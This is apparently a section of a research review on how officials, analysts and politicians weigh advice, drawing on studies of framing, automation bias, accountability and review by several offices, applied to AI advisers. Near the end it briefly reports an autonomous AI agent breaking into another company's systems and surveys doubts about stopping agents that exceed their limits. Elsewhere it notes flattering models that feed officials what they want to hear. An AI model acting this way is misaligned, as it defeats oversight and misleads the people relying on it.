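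A related simulation with American decision-makers supports his concern about people who expect AI to replace them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) found that most participants became wary and less assertive when AI tools shaped key events, but those who saw AI as a full replacement for their work did not. Education also did less to make that group choose prudently. Participants already held this belief before the simulation, so another trait, such as a taste for risk, could have caused both the belief and the behaviour.

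### Experience and framing

Security professionals may be swayed more by how a model words a choice than by what it recommends. A framing effect occurs when describing the same options differently changes which one people choose. In a classic example, a disease threatens 600 people. One plan would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain plan. But when the same plans are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, most prefer the gamble.

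Reyna and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 problems of this kind to American intelligence agents, college students and other adults. Although the agents make risky decisions for a living, their choices depended more on the framing than the students' did, and the agents were more confident in them. The other adults fell in between.

The researchers think experience teaches people to decide more by the gist of a situation ("some people will live" or "some people will die") than by exact numbers. This usually serves them well, because the gist is often what matters. When the researchers changed the problems to emphasise the gist, students became as biased as the agents. The experiment involved only a few dozen agents and no AI, so it can't show whether agents would accept a machine's framing. But it weakens the assumption that experience protects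 against every kind of influence.

Defense One (2026) quotes a researcher, Dehghani, who fears that language models' step-by-step style may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. But the same intuition seems to have made the agents more sensitive to framing, so a model that presented the numbers under both framings might help them. A model that used only one framing could do harm, and models used framing in about a third of their replies in the audit of everyday questions.

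### Analysts using language models

Little of this research involves language models, even though governments are now giving them to their analysts. In *VisPile* (2025), six US intelligence analysts each spent an hour with a tool that uses a language model to search and compare documents. They mostly tried what one called "features for not reading documents". Another trusted the model over their own ability to find information in a large collection.

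This trial tested the software on practice data, and the researchers did not plant errors to see whether the analysts would catch them. Even so, it shows a possible weakness, because experience helps an analyst catch false claims about documents she has read, but helps much less if she relies on the model to tell her what is in them.

Pfaff (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal that makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment. She calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" the intelligence community has adopted, after a long history of adopting other tools.

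Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts, who do a comparable job, after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40 percent more sources and covered 34 percent more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 percent. The increase was largest when they had a lot to process. The researchers think the analysts struggled to combine a wider range of information into one forecast.

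The researchers did not randomly assign who adopted the platform, though they report that the effect was specific to it. The 2023 models were also far weaker than current ones, which may do more of the combining themselves. Still, an intelligence agency that judged tools by the number of sources in its analysts' reports would have considered the platform a success.

None of the experiments with soldiers and security professionals tested sustained argument. The adviser in the aircraft task gave a one-line identification and could not reply to an objection, whereas the models that beat champion debaters made about 37 claims in a conversation. A cadet who trusts her own reading of a picture over a label may still change her mind when a model argues at length that she has misread it.

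Wargames could provide such a test. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds formed 48 teams and advised an imaginary US president during a crisis near Taiwan. The study compared the teams' choices with those of language models, but the teams did not use the models as advisers. In a future version, half of the teams could consult a model that argued for escalation and half a model that argued for restraint. The difference between the two groups' choices would show how much the models had influenced them, but not which advice was better, because the game has no best answer.

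The closest evidence so far on how professionals handle a model's drafts comes from cybersecurity. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. The companion drafted a report with a verdict on each alert, and added a recommendation unless it classified the alert as harmless. Analysts deleted 24 of the 40 recommendations attached to "uncertain" verdicts and 10 of the 30 attached to "malicious" ones.

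These analysts were willing to overrule the AI, but those who deleted its recommendation still reused a median of 94 percent of its draft, compared with 97 percent for those who kept it. Much of the reused text may have been plain facts about the alert that didn't need rewriting. The researchers were also observing real work, so they could not vary the wording to test its effect. But if officials treat drafts the same way, the desk officer in the foreign ministry could cross out the advice to evacuate embassy families and still send her minister a memo about "offensive preparations".

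## How do politicians and civil servants respond to evidence and advice?

The minister who reads the desk officer's memo is a politician, and most of the people who comment on it first are civil servants. Researchers have tested both groups, though with tables of figures, research findings and short recommendations rather than chatbots. In these experiments, politicians often misread evidence that went against their political views but were fairly open to evidence on subjects where they had no political position to defend.

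### Do findings from the public apply to elites?

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered experiments that researchers had run in the same form on ordinary people and on elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. In most of the 162 comparisons, drawn from 26 studies, he found no clear difference between the two groups. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the effects differed significantly in 39 comparisons (24 percent), or in 19 (12 percent) after a correction for running so many tests. Chance alone would produce about eight significant differences at the usual 5 percent level, so some of the differences are real.

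Guntermann and Lenz confirmed this result but doubt how much it proves, because most of the experiments seem to have influenced neither elites nor the public, and so couldn't show a difference between them. After they removed unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, only 28 effects on the public and 30 on elites were statistically significant. Of the 30 significant effects on elites, 19 (63 percent) differed from the effect on the public.

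That figure probably errs in the other direction, by exaggerating the gap between elites and the public. Elite samples are small, so some of the 30 effects will have been picked out because they looked large by chance. These counts also don't show which group reacted more. They support using results from the public as a first guess about officials, but not as a substitute for testing officials.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 American foreign policy leaders with those of 20,479 members of the public, surveyed between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what Peez, a political scientist in Frankfurt, calls "mundane" differences in education, age and income, rather than from anything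 people learn in office. But the groups can disagree even when the correlation is high. If leaders' support for every policy were 15 points higher than the public's, the correlation would be perfect.

If demographics explain most of the difference, officials should respond to an AI roughly as other educated people do. That is not very reassuring, because more educated people were only slightly more resistant in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

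Politicians may be easier to sway than other people in some ways. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than other people to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and to choose whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Whether outcomes were described as gains or losses also strongly affected the risks they took. If these results carry over to ministers, a model could steer a minister towards a policy simply by drafting a list of options that presents it as the status quo.

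### Unwelcome evidence

In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 responded. Each saw a table showing how many people were satisfied or dissatisfied with each of two providers of a public service, either schools or road maintenance, and had to say which provider did better. The table gave only raw counts, so councillors had to work out, for example, that one school satisfied 84 percent of parents and the other 75 percent. The researchers told them that the figures were invented.

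About three-quarters of the councillors chose the right provider when the table labelled the two A and B, but when the labels were public and private, their answers depended on their politics. Danish parties have long argued about whether private companies should deliver public services. An estimated 84 to 98 percent of the councillors whose views on this best matched the figures answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views conflicted with the figures most. This is an example of motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward the conclusion they want. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a bias of similar size.

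A further test varied the amount of evidence. Councillors saw results for one, three or five kinds of rehabilitation after injury, all equally favourable to the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between supporters and opponents of private provision grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased. Supporters became more accurate, while opponents' accuracy hardly changed. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but that increase could be due to chance.

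This seems to conflict with the finding that AI persuades people more when it makes more claims, but the two situations differ. Each extra row in the table repeated the same kind of evidence and required more arithmetic, whereas a model can offer a new argument or answer an objection. The Danish test also measured whether councillors read the figures correctly, not whether they changed their minds about private provision.

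### Making politicians explain themselves

Having to justify a judgement often makes people more careful. Among the students who reviewed AI suggestions for a research proposal, those who had to write short justifications accepted fewer flawed suggestions. Researchers tested a similar requirement on 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public, using figures on care for the elderly. They told some participants to expect to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. The table gives the estimated share of right answers among people whose views conflicted most with the figures and among those whose views agreed most.

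| Group | Figures against their view | Figures for their view | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Politicians, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Having to justify their answers made politicians more biased. It seemed to make the public less biased, although that effect on its own could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answer spent about a fifth longer studying the information than those who did not, so laziness doesn't explain the politicians' result. Politicians apparently put the extra effort into defending their side.

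Councillors with at least five years in office accounted for the increase in bias, while those elected a year earlier showed none. In their written arguments, the veterans tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them, and more often turned to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. The researchers did not design the experiment to compare newcomers with veterans, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it is plausible that politicians learn on the job to argue from a fixed position, since voters may punish them for changing their minds. Requiring officials to explain why they accepted an AI's advice might therefore help with desk officers but backfire with ministers.

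### Professionals who are supposed to be neutral

Civil servants have less reason than politicians to defend a party line, and many work under rules that require impartiality. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and DFID, then Britain's aid department. Some saw a table of results from a skin cream trial, while others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a higher minimum wage on the incomes of the poor. The researchers chose numbers that mislead anyone who looks at only one row or column.

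Of the staff, 65 percent interpreted the numbers correctly when they were about the skin cream, but only 45 percent did when they were about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. People trained in economics were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's when the subject was the minimum wage.

Ideology explains only part of this drop. When the results went against their views, staff with the most extreme opinions on income inequality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those with neutral opinions. Accuracy fell by 20 points, so neutral staff must also have done much worse on the minimum wage question. That question had a more complicated description and was about a study without random assignment, which may have confused people whatever their politics.

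Banuri and colleagues also gave the staff a version of the disease problem, on which framing had strongly affected intelligence agents' answers. Only 22 percent chose the gamble when the options described people saved, compared with 65 percent when they described people dying. In a small follow-up, 78 DFID economists answered both kinds of question alone and then again in pairs. Accuracy on the minimum wage question rose 12 percent after they talked, though the economists may have improved because they were seeing the question a second time. Discussion did not reduce the effect of framing. Colleagues who discuss an AI's draft may therefore catch a misread table more easily than slanted wording.

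### An adviser who agrees

This kind of stubbornness protects politicians against an AI adviser only when the adviser contradicts them. If a model misreads the Danish table on care for the elderly in a way that favours a councillor's side, the true figures must be against her. Among councillors with the strongest views who saw figures against their side, about 43 percent made the same mistake without any help, so many would have no reason to question the model. If the model's mistake goes against her side, the true figures are in her favour, and only 8 percent of the councillors with the strongest views misread such figures. If councillors had to give a justification, these shares would be 56 and 2 percent.

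The same politician can therefore look sceptical or gullible depending on which way the model errs. A minister who has spent two years improving relations with the neighbour may demand the evidence behind an estimated 60 percent chance of attack but accept an estimate of 5 percent without question. Someone who wanted to influence her would do best to strengthen and extend what she already believes. An agreeable model could do some of this without anyone planning it. GPT-4 agreed with people more often than human persuaders did in the comparison on lifestyle choices, and participants in the conspiracy experiments rated a model that supported their suspicions as more collaborative.

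Politicians' tendency to explain away evidence may not protect them from persuasion by a language model. A councillor could dismiss the table without being challenged, but a language model can reply to her explanation. Committed believers in conspiracy theories had also resisted ordinary corrections, yet many became less sure of their beliefs once a model addressed their own reasons. Nobody has tested whether politicians would respond the same way on a question that divides their parties.

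### Mayors who changed their minds

Politicians can also be quite receptive. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested 764 Brazilian local officials, nearly half of them mayors, at conferences. The officials first estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up tickets for a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the US, to learn the result of a real study of such a programme in Colombia, Jamaica or the United States. Almost all were willing to give up some tickets. Most received the result without giving up any, so the researchers could also observe officials who wouldn't have given up many.

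On average, the officials' revised estimates gave about a third of the weight to the study and two-thirds to their own first estimates. This is close to the average weight of advice in experiments on other people, which is 0.39. But about 28 percent of the officials didn't change their estimate at all, 43 percent moved part of the way toward the study's result, 13 percent overshot it and 15 percent moved away from it. They could answer only in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, so rounding probably exaggerates both the number who didn't change their estimate and the number who overshot.

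The officials gave more weight to larger studies (0.46) than to smaller ones (0.33), but the difference should arguably have been greater. The smaller studies had about 130 participants. An official who gives such a study a weight of 0.33 is treating her own first guess as worth about 260 participants, since 130/(130 + 260) = 0.33. By the same reasoning, she should give the larger studies, which had 1,420 and 4,667 participants, weights of 1,420/(1,420 + 260) = 0.85 and 4,667/(4,667 + 260) = 0.95. This assumes that a programme works equally well everywhere, and an official who thinks her town differs from Colombia has good reason to discount even a very large study.

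Hjort and colleagues then tested whether information changes policy. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent. Across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the increase was only about 4 points (0.38 × 10).

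This effect was still visible long after most of AI's effect on British policy attitudes had faded. One explanation is that a mayor has to be convinced only once to start sending letters, after which the municipality can keep sending them without her. The municipalities' tax officials, some of whom had not attended the session, also changed their beliefs about the letters. But the letters are cheap and easy to send, and they bring in money. The session may also have worked partly by reminding mayors of a policy they already knew. Persuading a mayor to adopt an expensive programme that her party opposes would probably be harder.

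### When policymakers listen

Politicians may resist evidence mainly when it threatens a position they have to defend, which would explain why the Danish and Brazilian results differ. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of confirmation bias, but few Brazilian mayors are likely to have had a position against reminder letters to defend. Because this explanation comes from comparing different countries and tasks, it should be tested by showing the same politicians evidence both on subjects where they have a position to defend and on subjects where they don't.

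Even open-minded policymakers can weigh evidence badly. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers began more optimistic about development programmes than researchers, and more certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Participants overall changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. The Brazilian experiment found no such preference for good news, so that bias may depend on the setting. But both studies suggest that policymakers underuse information about precision. If they treat an AI's estimates the same way, a minister may react similarly to "60 percent" whether it rests on strong evidence or almost none.

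Policymakers also care who gives the advice. *Local knowledge, formal evidence, and policy decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and Kc, 2025) reports a choice experiment in which policymakers were willing to accept a programme with a 5-point smaller estimated effect on school enrolment rates if a local expert recommended it. A language model has no such standing of its own, so a minister might discount its advice if she knew it came from one. But if a desk officer adopts the model's recommendation and signs the memo, the minister will read it as the advice of someone who has followed the country concerned for years.

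### Algorithms in public administration

Two sets of experiments from the Netherlands tested how people respond to algorithmic advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) tested for automation bias by giving people a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt the prediction. Neither of the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

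The second experiment did find what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned, with no clear difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human. Giving an official the final say is therefore a poor safeguard against a discriminatory system, because she may overrule it mainly when it contradicts the stereotype.

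In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants took the test. They didn't defer to the algorithm either, and they showed no selective adherence. This could mean that professionals are fairer, but the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on an algorithm that discriminated and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, a vivid failure in their own government may be more effective than the on-screen warnings that helped so little with writing assistants, though the alertness could fade. Civil servants weren't tested before the scandal, so its effect can't be separated from that of their training.

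Police officers followed advice selectively, favouring advice that matched their own judgement rather than a stereotype. In *Just like I thought*, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether its recommendation agreed with the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust.

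An officer who behaves this way will catch the system's mistakes when her intuition is right, but she will also reject its corrections when her intuition is wrong. This is less useful than relying on the system only as far as it is accurate, because a ministry buys such a system partly to find out where its staff are mistaken. The officers' behaviour resembles how the Danish councillors treated unwelcome figures, even though the officers had no party to defend.

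None of these experiments used a language model, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether one can persuade legislators or civil servants. Researchers could run a simple test by repeating the Danish survey with a model that explains the table and answers questions about it. They would randomly vary whether the model's reading is right and whether it suits the councillor's politics. If 954 councillors took part again, each of the four groups would have about 238 members, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points between two groups. The gap between welcome and unwelcome figures in the original survey was 35 points, so the effect of a model that halved the gap or widened it by half should be clearly detectable.

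## Does the way governments work protect officials or expose them?

The experiments on mayors, councillors and cadets mostly tested people one at a time, but governments rarely leave an important paper to one person. The desk officer's memo on the troop build-up may go to her director, the defence and intelligence desks and the minister's private office before the minister reads it. Any of these people could point out that the same units brought field hospitals last year. But they could all miss it because they are busy, the tool has always been right before, or they asked the same model. There is little direct evidence on how these safeguards work with language models, so most of the evidence below comes from studies of pilots, students and business professionals.

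### A tool that is usually right

Checking an accurate system's answers takes time and seldom turns up a mistake. An official who has checked fifty answers and found one small mistake has good reason to spend her next hour on something else, so rare errors can get through even if she is neither lazy nor gullible. This may be why Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with constantly accurate systems.

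Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on this habit, which they call complacency, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, as they do in most government offices. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They also conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That leaves open the possibility that training could reduce it, and the review is older than language models.

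A hypothetical example shows how much harm complacency can do. Suppose a ministry asks a model 1,000 questions a year, and checking an answer always reveals any error.

| Model | Errors | Missed if staff check half the answers | Missed if staff check one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Newer, wrong 2% of the time | 20 | 10 | 18 |

If staff checked half of the older model's answers and check one in ten of the newer model's, missed errors fall from 50 to 18. The ministry is better off, even though staff now miss 90 percent of the errors the model makes. Complacency outweighs the improvement only if the model gets slightly better and staff check much less. For example, if the newer model had an error rate of 6 percent and staff checked one answer in ten, they would miss 54 errors.

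This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and evenly spread, which may be too optimistic. Retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write in the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the Pentagon's early military algorithms failed where the data was worst and the stakes were highest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions concern crises, and 12 of the newer model's 20 errors are on those questions. Staff who check one answer in ten would miss about 11 of the 12. The older model, if its errors were spread evenly, would make five errors about crises, and staff who checked half its answers would miss two or three. A ministry can therefore be worse off in a crisis if a model's good record on routine questions leads staff to check fewer of its answers.

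Staff would do better to check the model more on the kinds of question where it is less reliable, but they first need to know which those are. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and they didn't know its accuracy, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers told them how accurate it was. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew its accuracy.

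The result suggests that governments should test models on the kinds of questions they deal with and tell staff the scores. Many of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said the US government can't test models independently and has to rely on vendors' claims. Testing also has to come early, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's first experiences with a system strongly shaped how they used it later.

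### Accountable for what?

Officials usually have to answer for their work, which ought to make them check more carefully than paid volunteers do, but the effect seems to depend on what they answer for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have this benefit. A desk officer whose director checks only whether memos arrive on time lacks the kind of accountability that reduced errors in the study.

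Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested working pilots in computerised, airline-style cockpits and found that telling them they would be held accountable made no significant difference. A later analysis of the same data found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may do both. The instruction may have added little because pilots already know they are responsible for the aircraft. The same might be true of officials, in which case reminding them again that they are responsible for AI-assisted work would change little.

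Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that there is surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with automation. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a newer registered experiment running until December 2027, participants forecast demand for a product. The researchers separately vary how much participants trust the AI tool and whether they are accountable for its errors, so they should be able to tell the two effects apart.

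More accountability might also make people reject good advice. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla expect people to examine an adviser's flaws more critically when accountability is high, and point out that people punish algorithms more than humans for being imperfect. An official told that a model is right 90 percent of the time might then think mostly about the 10 percent it gets wrong. Accountability doesn't always make people more accurate, either. Danish councillors who had to justify their answers became more biased toward their own side.

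How an organisation shares out blame may matter more than how much blame there is. Suppose the desk officer expects 10 units of blame if she overrules the model and is wrong, but only 4 if she follows it and it is wrong, because she can say that everyone uses it. If she thinks the model is 60 percent likely to be wrong, she can expect 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 units of blame for following it and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overruling it. She will be tempted to follow advice she believes is probably wrong. At these rates, she would overrule the model only if she was more than 71 percent sure it was wrong (10/14). An agency that treated any use of a chatbot as carelessness would instead tempt her to reject advice she believed was probably right.

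The numbers above are invented, but published work raises the same concern. Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, writes that it would be a nightmare for good government if agencies deflected responsibility by saying "the computer did it." In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) argues that a named human should own each task from start to finish. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that accepting a tool's output becomes the sensible choice for each employee when time is short, managers set productivity targets and superiors approve of the tool. Both arguments draw on experience and theory, and neither source measures how often these problems occur.

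### Ministers who don't take advice

People with power seem to take less advice, which might protect a minister from a persuasive model. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, 208 professionals about to start business school rated their own power at work, such as their say over hiring and pay. About four colleagues of each professional then rated how open he or she was to advice.

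People who reported having more power took slightly less advice, according to their colleagues' ratings. Someone one standard deviation higher in power scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on advice-taking, and this weak relationship was clear only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how good a leader the colleagues thought the person was. The participants were 28 years old on average and far from the top of government.

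In the second study, 63 students guessed the tuition fees at seven universities, saw estimates presented as another student's, and could then revise their own. The estimates they saw were the true fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Students moved 45 percent of the way toward them on average, and each extra point on a seven-point scale of personal power was associated with about 6 percentage points less movement. Power also reduced advice-taking in the other two studies, which were experiments that made some people feel more powerful than others. In the last one, the people with more power ended up less accurate. Across the studies, See and colleagues attribute much of the effect to power making people surer of their first answer, so that they see less need for a second opinion.

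Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, report much larger effects. In their study, 107 students wrote a few sentences about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or a trip to the supermarket. The students then received advice while guessing strangers' weights from photographs. Those who wrote about having power ignored the advice completely in 66 percent of their judgements, compared with 34 percent for the supermarket group and 26 percent for those who wrote about lacking power.

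In another experiment, Tost and colleagues told some participants that the adviser had scored in the top 5 percent. People made to feel powerless ignored this expert 7 percent of the time, while people made to feel powerful did so 56 percent of the time, about as often as they ignored an average performer. The researchers suggest that experts make powerful people feel competitive. When the researchers encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative, these participants gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice.

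These effects are surprisingly large for a few sentences of writing. Gino is also an author of the experiments on anxiety and advice, and these results need independent confirmation for the same reason. The studies by See and colleagues, which she did not work on, are better evidence that the effect exists, and their survey suggests it is small among people at work.

Even if power does make people confident enough to discount advice, whether that protects a minister depends on which view she forms first. Suppose she thinks the chance of an attack is 20 percent and then sees the model's estimate of 60. If she gives advice a weight of 0.4, she ends up at 36 percent. If power lowers that weight to 0.15, she ends up at 26. But if she has no view of her own, asks the model first and adopts its 60 percent, the same confidence makes it harder for an analyst to correct the model's error. When the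 analyst tells her that the right figure is 20, a weight of 0.4 would bring her down to 44 percent, but a weight of 0.15 only to 54.

The advisers in these studies were people, or participants believed they were. If powerful people resist experts because they feel competitive, a minister might resist a model less than a human expert, since a model has no rank or reputation to rival hers. She would then be least open to the people who could correct the model. No study has tested this, and a minister might equally feel insulted by a machine that contradicts her. The survey by See and colleagues also can't show how leaders treat their staff, because it excluded ratings from the participants' direct reports.

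### Three reviewers and one model

Review by several people works well if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 40 percent chance of catching an error in the desk officer's memo. All three will miss it 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent of the time, so at least one will catch it about 78 percent of the time.

Now suppose that half the time, all three reviewers check the memo by asking the model that helped write it, and the model repeats its error. They catch the error in none of those cases and in 78 percent of the others, or 39 percent overall, which is no better than one reviewer working independently. The memo still carries three signatures, so the minister may trust it more than a memo with one.

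Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these cases. A model asked to criticise a memo may find an error it made while drafting, and different companies' models won't make all the same mistakes. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding people doesn't necessarily remove it. In a study without AI, framing affected British aid economists' choices just as much after they discussed their answers in pairs.

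One workshop gives some idea of how a group might respond to an AI adviser. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked technology and regional experts to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and predict the results, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The group now had one more source of advice to assess before trusting it, and the discussion slowed down.

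Many practitioners fear the opposite, that AI will speed up decisions until people can no longer control them. Both could happen. The experts in the workshop were using the system for the first time and knew its advice came from a machine. A group that had used it every day for a year might ask fewer questions, and would have even less reason to ask them if the model's analysis came in a memo under a trusted colleague's name.

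Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could also either reduce or worsen groupthink, the tendency of a close group to settle on one view without testing it. An AI could suggest options nobody had considered or challenge the plan everyone favours. But if members of the group think it is more reliable than they are, they may converge on its answer, especially when time is short. One participant compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there. A junior analyst would have to be very confident to disagree with Kissinger, and even experienced experts might keep an unusual idea to themselves.

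Reviewers can also make the same mistake without using the same model. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that people see other governments' actions as more coordinated and deliberate than they are. In one version of the crisis, intelligence suggested that China had automated part of its decision-making, and the experts struggled to tell whether humans or machines had decided on China's moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh fear that officials would treat a malfunction as a deliberate attack. They cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accident that killed Americans when it involved an adversary's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only a human operator. If an AI adviser also interpreted such an accident as deliberate, its error would match what the group already suspected, and the group might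 not think to question it.

The agency that builds an AI adviser chooses its data and assumptions, so Chivvis and Kavanagh expect a defence ministry's system to recommend different options from a foreign ministry's. Rich agencies can build better systems, which in the United States would probably favour the Pentagon. Agencies with different models would at least disagree openly, but if the others adopted the Pentagon's model, that disagreement could disappear before officials met.

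The workshop shows how experts reasoned about an imagined assistant. Nobody measured whether the assistant's advice changed their decisions, so the workshop is useful for finding ways a group could go wrong, but it can't show how likely those mistakes are.

### How a staff paper gets written

At the Pentagon, most papers begin with an action officer, a staff member who analyses a problem, writes the paper and gets other offices to comment on it. Canter, who has done this job there, in the White House and in the intelligence community, divides the work into five stages: setting the task, assigning it to an office, analysing the problem, producing a paper or briefing, and making sure the decision is carried out.

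The process already fails without AI. Canter describes a task to merge several streams of operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision tool. A senior official signed the order days before leaving office and named no one to contact. The task went to the wrong office several times and was weeks overdue when it reached Canter. It relied on infrastructure that didn't exist, required burdensome reports from senior executives and had no standing body to oversee it. He thinks AI could have sent the task to the right office sooner and improved the analysis, but that too much automation would probably have made a bad idea look legitimate.

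Canter considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. He wants action officers to work out the main questions themselves before they use a model. He also worries that models which flatter their users will worsen the "yes men" problem, in which subordinates tell superiors what they want to hear. A subordinate who suspects that the minister favours a hard line could have a model write a polished case for one in seconds. Canter would rather use a model as a devil's advocate to attack the plan.

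Some of his proposals would weaken the protection that layers of review provide. He suggests that an automated system could skip certain offices when delay would do more harm than incomplete coordination, though he acknowledges the risk of homogenised thought and prefers simple, human-written rules for these decisions. At the rates in the example above, cutting three independent reviewers to one would reduce the share of errors caught from 78 to 40 percent. The loss would be much smaller if all three offices were going to ask the same model anyway. The ministry should therefore find out how its offices check papers before it decides which ones to skip.

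Canter also suggests that AI could write a senior official's talking points in a style learned from their past correspondence. This would save time, but the official might examine an argument less closely when it sounds like something they would say. This is a guess based on the writing experiments, in which people came to treat an assistant's suggestions as their own ideas.

### What practitioners say about the risk

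Many people in national security are aware of these weaknesses. In written answers to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, practitioners named overreliance and automation bias as a challenge. Fifty-five percent picked AI-generated intelligence products that influence analysis as a leading threat from information warfare. Yet 73 percent chose intelligence analysis and early warning as one of the functions that could benefit most from AI.

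*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) found little confidence that oversight would work automatically. When asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48 percent of respondents said it would depend entirely on how the system was set up, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. These views may have hardened since, because the survey closed just before news that an autonomous AI agent had broken into another company's systems.

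The researchers sent 350 invitations, recruited partly through participants' suggestions, and collected 16 of the 111 responses in interviews, so the percentages don't represent national security staff in general. More importantly, the survey asked practitioners about their beliefs but didn't test whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. Someone who wrote that the community relies too much on AI may also have been thinking of colleagues rather than themselves.

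An agency could measure this directly by planting known errors in practice papers and sending them through the usual offices. Only some of the papers would carry an AI's endorsement, and the agency would record which offices, if any, caught each error. If three offices each caught 40 percent of the errors but all missed the same ones, the agency would learn that the three reviews together caught no more errors than one.
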